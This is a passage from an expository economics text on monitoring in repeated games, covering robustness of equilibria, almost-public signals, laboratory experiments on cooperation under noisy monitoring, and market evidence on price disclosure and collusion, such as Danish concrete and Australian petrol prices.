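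These results leave many of the earlier constructions intact.

| Earlier construction | Why players respond to the information | Result with small preference differences |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 sees the first move in the two-move game | The move affects player 2's own payoff | TL survives |
| Player 2 sees l or r after the coin toss | The signal changes the likelihood of T and B | Survives if the coin favours T slightly |
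| Players see a public signal in the prisoner's dilemma | The others respond to it too | Not ruled out |
| Players announce matching private numbers | A player's number predicts the partner's announcement | Honest reporting survives |
| Player 2 sees a noisy signal in the δ = 1/6 game | The signal helps predict player 1's next action | Not ruled out, because player 1 randomises |

The coin must favour T because a fair coin leaves player 2 indifferent between L and R after l.

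The C, D, P game has a different weakness. Against an opponent who plays P, D and P both yield 1. If preferences vary slightly, some players will choose D, which gives the others good reason to avoid P, since P yields 0 against D. Players then can't rely on PP as a punishment, so first-round cooperation fails too. If PP instead gave each player 1.2, anyone at least 94% sure of facing P would be willing to play P. Perfect monitoring, the auditor and the matching numbers would all still deter a first-round deviation.

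Barton suggests two ways to rescue equilibria that rely on irrelevant information. One is to make the information matter to the player, for example by assuming that people's preferences depend on how others have treated them. The other is to make it help predict what others will do, either through correlated signals or because players randomise. A player who randomised knows something about their past action that others can only infer, so a private signal about that action can help others predict what the player will do next.

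Randomising can also make atonement possible, where a guilty player accepts a worse outcome so that cooperation can resume quickly. Perfect public equilibria can't include atonement because a guilty player has to behave like an innocent one after the same public signal. In Barton's game with three players who see only total contributions, a one-round punishment with atonement supports full contributions when δ is at least 0.25. A similar public plan without atonement requires a δ of at least about 0.375. These figures assume that the total is exact and preferences are known. For noisy totals and private preferences, Barton gives only an informal argument, which suggests that noisier monitoring requires more randomising and more lenient punishments.

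Another reply is to treat the original equilibria as an upper bound. When preference differences are small, each equilibrium of the perturbed game is generally close to some equilibrium of the original game. An analyst's upper bound on a cartel's profit therefore remains approximately valid, but a designer can't assume that a plan that reaches the bound will work in the perturbed game.

Players may also be uncertain about patience. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium at every sufficiently high discount factor δ. For almost all payoffs and noisy public signals, play after each public history must be either non-random or a stage-game equilibrium. Other kinds of randomising generally require a player to be exactly indifferent between actions, which happens only at particular values of δ.

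### Signals that are almost public

Public signals may be slightly private in practice, because two firms can read the same market report and draw different conclusions. Mailath and Morris (2002) studied this kind of problem in *Repeated Games with Almost Public Monitoring*. The noisy prisoner's dilemma shows why it matters how long players remember a bad signal.

With the blunt signal and δ = 0.8, the simple plan from the section on public signals is still an equilibrium when each player independently misreads the signal 1% of the time. Under this plan, players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one. At these payoffs, a player prefers to cooperate if the partner will cooperate with probability above about 0.69, and otherwise prefers to defect. A player who reads "good" is at least 96% sure that the partner did too, and one who reads "bad" is at least 90% sure that the partner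 also read "bad", so both prefer to follow the plan. The misreadings lower the payoff from a cooperative round onwards only from 0.846 to 0.835.

Permanent punishment, in which the players defect forever after the first bad signal, is less robust. With a truly public signal, it is an equilibrium that gives each player about 0.71, and every deviation is strictly unprofitable. With private readings, a player might read "bad" in the first round, start defecting and then read "good" ten times in a row. Good signals are more common when the partner is still cooperating, so the player is now about 88% sure that the first reading was wrong or that the partner missed the bad signal, and would rather resume cooperating. A long enough run of good readings has this effect however small the error rate is, as long as it isn't zero.

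The plan that gave each player 0.875 also ends in permanent defection, and its punishments are barely large enough to deter deviation. A designer who expects small differences in how players read the signal should therefore prefer the simple plan, despite its slightly lower payoff.

The players can also restore a shared history by announcing what they saw. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, study players who see private signals, send public messages in every round and base their play only on those messages. They require that, after every public history, any player's deviation that matters, in an action or a message, lower that player's payoff by at least a fixed amount η > 0.

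In the prisoner's dilemma, a margin raises the required punishment. Before we add reading errors, the best strongly symmetric payoff falls to

v = 1 − (g + η)(1 − p)/(p − q),

provided that the players are patient enough. With the blunt signal and η = 0.1, it falls from 0.875 to 0.85.

With reading errors, the announcements must also be honest. A player who reads "bad" might announce "good", hoping that the partner misread the signal. To prevent this, the players can punish conflicting announcements more than two announcements of "bad". With a 1% error rate, the punishment for a conflict must be at least 12% larger. If it is 25% larger, honesty is strictly better, and the players can earn up to about 0.84 each.

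In earlier work, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima made players willing to tell the truth by ensuring that their messages didn't affect their own future payoffs. This leaves players indifferent about what they say. McLean and colleagues avoid that indifference by making lies reduce the liar's payoff. They prove a folk theorem that requires the messages to reveal deviations and distinguish between different players' deviations.

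The margin also limits how harshly players can punish one another. They can hold a player close to the minmax payoff only if some way of doing so makes that player's best action better than every alternative by at least η. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition for η up to 0.5, because defecting against a defector is better than cooperating by 0.5. The original C, D, P game fails it because D and P tie against P. If that game were repeated forever, no uniformly strict equilibrium could give a player a payoff below 1 + η.

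### Other equilibria under the same signals

A plan can pass all these tests and still fail because the players settle on another equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, studies this problem in one-shot games with simultaneous moves. When players are uncertain about facts that affect payoffs, a designer can safely consider only obedient recommendations in every such game if and only if she judges signals by the equilibrium she likes best.

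In one of Whitmeyer's examples, each of two players has a target action, and chance decides which of them is the leader. The leader does best to hit their target whatever the follower does, and the follower does best to hit when the leader hits and miss when the leader misses. If the designer only recommends actions, by telling the players their targets, neither knows who leads, and both missing is an equilibrium as well as both hitting. If she also announces who leads, the leader hits and the follower does too, so the bad equilibrium in which both miss disappears.

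In a repeated game with simultaneous moves and known payoffs, signals about past actions can't remove every bad equilibrium, because players can always ignore the signals and repeat a stage-game equilibrium, such as DD in both rounds of the C, D, P game. The designer has more control in the two-move game. If player 2 sees the first move and makes no empty threats, TL is the only outcome and player 1 gets 2. With the coin toss, player 1 can average 5/2, but the same signals also allow an equilibrium in which B is followed by R and player 1 gets only 1.

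## Comparing the predictions with laboratory and market evidence

Theorems about monitoring describe sets of equilibria, but each group of players produces only one outcome, which may not be an equilibrium. The set may therefore have grown even if better signals don't change behaviour. Evidence can conflict with an upper bound if people cooperate more than any equilibrium allows, but this could be because the players care about one another's payoffs or don't see that they would gain by defecting. Evidence can show more directly which of the possible outcomes people tend to reach.

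### One game with three kinds of monitoring

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, kept the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma fixed and changed only what players learned about past actions. In the study's 2015 version, 206 people at New York University each played a series of repeated games with randomly chosen partners. Each game had a 0.1 probability of ending after each round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.9. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, a player gained 0.357 by defecting, whatever the partner did.

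The three treatments were perfect, public and private monitoring. Under public and private monitoring, each action produced a signal that was correct with probability 0.9. Both players saw both signals under public monitoring, while each saw only the signal about the partner under private monitoring. Payoffs had the same random element in all three treatments and revealed nothing beyond the signals. The cooperation rates below are from the last four games of each session.

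| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a sign of defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |

Over all rounds, people cooperated significantly more with noisy public signals than with perfect monitoring. Cooperation under private monitoring did not differ significantly from either.

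The theory gives little reason to expect a large fall in this game. Suppose each player starts by cooperating, always cooperates after a good signal about the partner, and cooperates with probability 0.63 after a bad one. Both players are then indifferent between cooperating and defecting in every round, so this is an equilibrium under both public and private monitoring. Each player's payoff is about 0.955, compared with a maximum of 1 under perfect monitoring. The players earned far less than these payoffs in all three treatments.

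The subjects also don't seem to have played the equilibrium in which players keep each other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In that equilibrium, players must respond more strongly to a noisy signal than to a perfect one, because a noisy signal detects fewer defections. The gap between their cooperation rates after good and bad signals should be 0.29 under perfect monitoring and 0.37 under noisy monitoring, whether public or private. The actual gaps were 0.35 under perfect, 0.25 under public and 0.30 under private monitoring, so people responded less to noisy signals, contrary to the prediction.

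To estimate strategies, Aoyagi and colleagues looked for the mixture of 15 candidate strategies that best fitted the choices. The most common were:

- **Perfect monitoring:** always defect (31%), copy the partner's last action (18%), and defect forever after one defection (12%).
- **Public monitoring:** always cooperate (20%), always defect (19%), and defect at least twice after two bad signals in a row (16%).
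- **Private monitoring:** always defect (27%), keep a running count of good and bad signals and defect when it falls below zero (20%), and defect forever after three bad signals in a row (10%).

A lenient strategy doesn't automatically punish a single bad signal. The estimated share of lenient strategies shows no statistically significant difference between perfect and private monitoring. However, players who had always cooperated were significantly more likely to keep cooperating after one sign of defection in either noisy treatment than under perfect monitoring. This leniency helps explain why noise harmed cooperation so little.

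### Why possible cooperation may not happen

Other payoffs lead to much less cooperation. Dvorak and Fehrler (2018), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared the same three kinds of monitoring with 458 participants, a continuation probability of 0.8 and signals that were again wrong 10% of the time. In rescaled payoffs, a player gained 1 by defecting on a cooperator, and a lone cooperator got −2. When players could not talk, only 28% to 43% of them cooperated in the first round of each of the last three games, and the kind of monitoring made no difference.

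Cooperation was still an equilibrium. Grim trigger, the strategy of defecting forever after the first sign of defection, requires a discount factor of only 0.5 with perfect monitoring and 0.65 with public monitoring. But a player who uses it does worse than by always defecting if the partner always defects. We can measure this risk by the share of partners who must also play grim trigger for the strategy to do as well as always defecting.

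| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aoyagi and colleagues' payoffs | 4% | 15% |
| Dvorak and Fehrler's payoffs | 40% | 76% |

Noise makes cooperation riskier in both games, even though cooperative equilibria still exist. Comparing equilibrium sets does not capture this effect, because in equilibrium each player correctly expects what the other will do.

Letting players chat for two minutes before the game reduced the risk. With chat, more than 91% cooperated in the first round of the last three games under each kind of monitoring. Across all games, average cooperation rose by 53 percentage points with perfect monitoring, 39 with public monitoring and 44 with private monitoring.

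With noisy signals, this cooperation fell over 11 rounds by 31 percentage points under public monitoring and 35 under private monitoring, compared with 10 under perfect monitoring. When players could also chat before every later round, it fell by only 8 points under public monitoring and less than 1 under private monitoring. The published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), also concludes that repeated communication matters for keeping cooperation high when monitoring is noisy.

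Awaya and Krishna's theory explains part of this result. Players can compare their private signals by talking, and many participants did report theirs honestly. But repeated chat also raised average cooperation by 17 points under public monitoring, where both players already saw all the signals. Talking made players more lenient and more willing to resume cooperation after a defection.

### Signals that help only by comparison

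*Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) tested the idea behind the matching numbers in the C, D, P game. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma saw a public signal about each player's action that was wrong with probability 0.2. In one treatment, the two signals were always identical if the players had chosen the same action and were independent otherwise. Different signals therefore proved that exactly one player had defected. In the control treatment, the signals were always independent. Neither pair of signals is a garbling of the other, so Kandori's theorem doesn't rank them.

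A player in the experiment gained 0.8 by defecting, and the continuation probability, which acts as the discount factor, was also 0.8. With correlated signals, players can cooperate permanently by agreeing to defect forever if the signals ever differ. This requires a discount factor of at least 0.54, and cooperating players never trigger the punishment. With independent signals, grim trigger requires at least 0.81, just above the experiment's discount factor. Bao and colleagues conclude that the control treatment has no cooperative perfect public equilibrium.

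That conclusion is too strong, because a milder plan earns the players more than 0 without correlation. Suppose each player cooperates after a good signal about the partner and cooperates with probability 0.074 after a bad one. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 0.8 today but raises the probability of a good signal by 0.6. This raises the partner's probability of cooperating in the next round by 0.6 × 0.926 = 0.556, which is worth 0.556 × 1.8 = 1, or 0.8 after discounting. The gain equals the loss, so both players are willing to follow the plan. If they start by cooperating, each earns about 0.73. Correlation therefore raises the best equilibrium payoff from at least 0.73 to 1, not from 0 to 1.

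In the last three games, the average cooperation rate was 78% with correlated signals and 79% with independent ones. With correlated signals, an estimated 56% of players used strategies that depended on whether the signals matched, and most of these players never forgave a mismatch. Because some participants defected, mismatches occurred and cooperation broke down. Over the first five rounds, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with correlated signals and 9 with independent ones.

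In the control treatment, an estimated 76% of players always cooperated. This can't be an equilibrium, because someone who always defected would earn at least 0.76 × 1.8 = 1.37 per round against such a population, compared with at most 1 from mutual cooperation. But the estimate uses only the first five rounds, so it may count some very lenient players as unconditional cooperators. All players could chat beforehand, which Bao and colleagues suggest may have made them care more about each other.

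In other experiments, information about the past had little effect by itself. In *Monitoring institutions in indefinitely repeated games* (Camera and Casari, 2017), anonymous group members could pay to learn about their counterparts' conduct or to create a public record of it. People used both options, but their groups cooperated no more than groups without monitoring. *Communication and Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thöni, 2020) studied firms that compete in several markets and found that verifiable information about past conduct raised prices only slightly. Non-binding messages about future conduct had a larger effect. But these messages, like the production forecasts that US car makers have published, reveal plans rather than past actions, so their effect isn't evidence about better monitoring.

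Information about the past can matter more when players can use it to punish a particular act. In *Treating customers like markets* (2026), three suppliers competed for ten simulated customers over 17 periods. Prices were highest and customers switched least when suppliers could both see rivals' past transactions and offer each customer a different price. Seeing the transactions let a supplier identify the rival that had taken its customer, and individual prices let it retaliate against that rival alone. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's home-market model, by contrast, firms can detect entry without this information, so the information mainly helps the entrant.

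### When firms gain or lose sight of rivals' prices

Market studies show how real firms behave when stakes are large, but they can't hold everything else fixed. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) describes how Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete competed in regional markets by offering secret discounts. The antitrust authority saw the secrecy as a sign of weak competition. In 1993 it decided to publish the prices individual firms actually charged for two grades of concrete in three regions.

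Within a year of the first publication, average reported prices rose by 15% to 20%. Albæk and colleagues argue that publication allowed firms to compete less fiercely. Stigler's account of secret price cuts would predict this.

A construction boom or a shortage of capacity could also have raised prices, but Albæk and colleagues find that neither explains much of the increase. In their supplement, they check for a local boom by comparing unemployment among construction workers in Aarhus county with the national figures. They also find the same broad price pattern for both grades of concrete. These checks make a boom a less likely explanation, but they don't establish what prices would have been without publication.

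Chile's government introduced online disclosure of petrol prices in stages, which allowed Luco (2019), in *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?*, to separate the effect of disclosure from changes that affected the whole country. Disclosure raised petrol stations' margins by 9% on average. The increase was smallest where consumers searched most for low prices, and in some of these areas margins fell.

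The difference between areas suggests that disclosure had two opposing effects. It helped stations see one another's prices, but it also helped drivers find cheaper petrol. The model in Luco's online appendix includes both by varying the share of informed consumers and the time firms take to notice a rival's deviation.

When more drivers compare prices, a price cut attracts more customers. The policy therefore changes the stations' payoffs as well as their information, so it is not an expansion. A test that isolates the effect of monitoring would have to give the prices only to the stations.

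An Australian platform called Informed Sources let major petrol retailers in Melbourne share each station's prices almost in real time, as Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) describe in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication*. The Australian competition authority brought a case in 2014, and after the settlement one firm lost access to the detailed data while its rivals kept theirs. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that price competition then weakened and margins rose.

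This appears to support the theory that privacy can help a cartel, but Byrne and colleagues propose a different mechanism. A firm that can't see its rivals' prices can't respond to them quickly, so it is in effect committed to its own price.

Commitment can raise prices without any threat of punishment. Suppose two stations have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + r litres when it charges p and its rival charges r. If they set prices simultaneously, both charge 3.33 and earn 22.2. If one commits to a price and the other then responds, the first charges 3.57 and earns 22.3, while the second charges 3.39 and earns 23.0. The second station gains more because it sees its rival's price before setting its own. The University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026) also reports higher profits for the rivals of the firm that lost access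 to price information.

The Australian result is therefore evidence about who can react to whom, as well as about monitoring. When a posted price stays in force for some time, a firm that learns a rival's last decision also learns its current price. Removing one firm's access to the data changes the effective order of moves, which an expansion must leave fixed. A partial ban by regulators may not work, since Byrne and colleagues' *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024) uses a theoretical model to show that removing only one participant from a price-sharing platform may fail to disrupt coordination.

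### Estimating payoffs without knowing what firms saw

Field data usually record what firms did but not everything they knew. Econometricians can still estimate the firms' payoffs using Bayes correlated equilibrium, the approach that *Testing Information Ordering for Strategic Agents* builds on. They treat the observed actions as recommendations that the firms obeyed, then keep every value of the unknown payoffs for which obeying could have been optimal.

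Suppose two firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. A firm earns 1 if it enters alone, 1 − θ if both enter, and 0 if it stays out. A researcher wants to estimate θ, the harm from competition, using data from many similar markets. Both firms enter in 20% of these markets, only firm 1 enters in 35%, only firm 2 enters in 35%, and neither enters in 10%.

When firm 1 enters, it must expect to do at least as well as by staying out:

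0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × (1 − θ) ≥ 0, so θ ≤ 2.75.

When firm 1 stays out, entering must not be more profitable:

0.35 × (1 − θ) + 0.10 × 1 ≤ 0, so θ ≥ 1.29.

Firm 2's conditions are the same, so the researcher can conclude that θ lies between 1.29 and 2.75, whatever the firms knew about each other's plans. A researcher who assumed that the firms chose independently would get a single estimate of 1.82, but independent firms with the same entry rates would both enter about 30% of the time, not 20%.

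In most applications, profits also depend on conditions that the researcher can't see, such as local demand. The researcher then tries each possible value of θ and uses a linear program to check whether some joint distribution of demand and actions fits the data and satisfies obedience. The method remains valid even if firms in different markets have different information or play different equilibria, provided the payoffs are the same, because inequalities that hold in every market also hold on average.

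This one-shot method can give the wrong answer when firms interact repeatedly. Suppose a researcher knows all the payoffs in the C, D, P game except the gain g from switching to D when both players are supposed to choose C. In the data, pairs always choose CC in the first round, then DD 90% of the time and PP 10%. Using the one-shot method, the researcher would conclude that g is at most 0, because the method ignores later punishment.

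Makris and Renou's dynamic version includes the second round. Players who cooperate can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 in that round, while a deviator can always get at least 1. Cooperation is therefore optimal under some signals only if g ≤ 1.8. The true value of g, 1, satisfies this condition.

The range can be very wide if the researcher knows little else. In a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains g whatever the other player does, Sugaya and Wolitzky's general bound implies that any cooperation in equilibrium requires g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), where δ is the continuation probability. In Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment, δ was 0.9, so the bound is g ≤ 9, while the true gain was 0.357.

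Knowing some of the firms' signals can narrow the range. If an authority published past prices, for example, the researcher can include them in the base game, and the firms must then be willing to obey after each published price. This requires data on whole sequences of prices and actions, and an estimate of the discount factor. For each remaining value of the payoffs, the researcher could then calculate the highest price that firms could sustain if the authority stopped publishing or published more.
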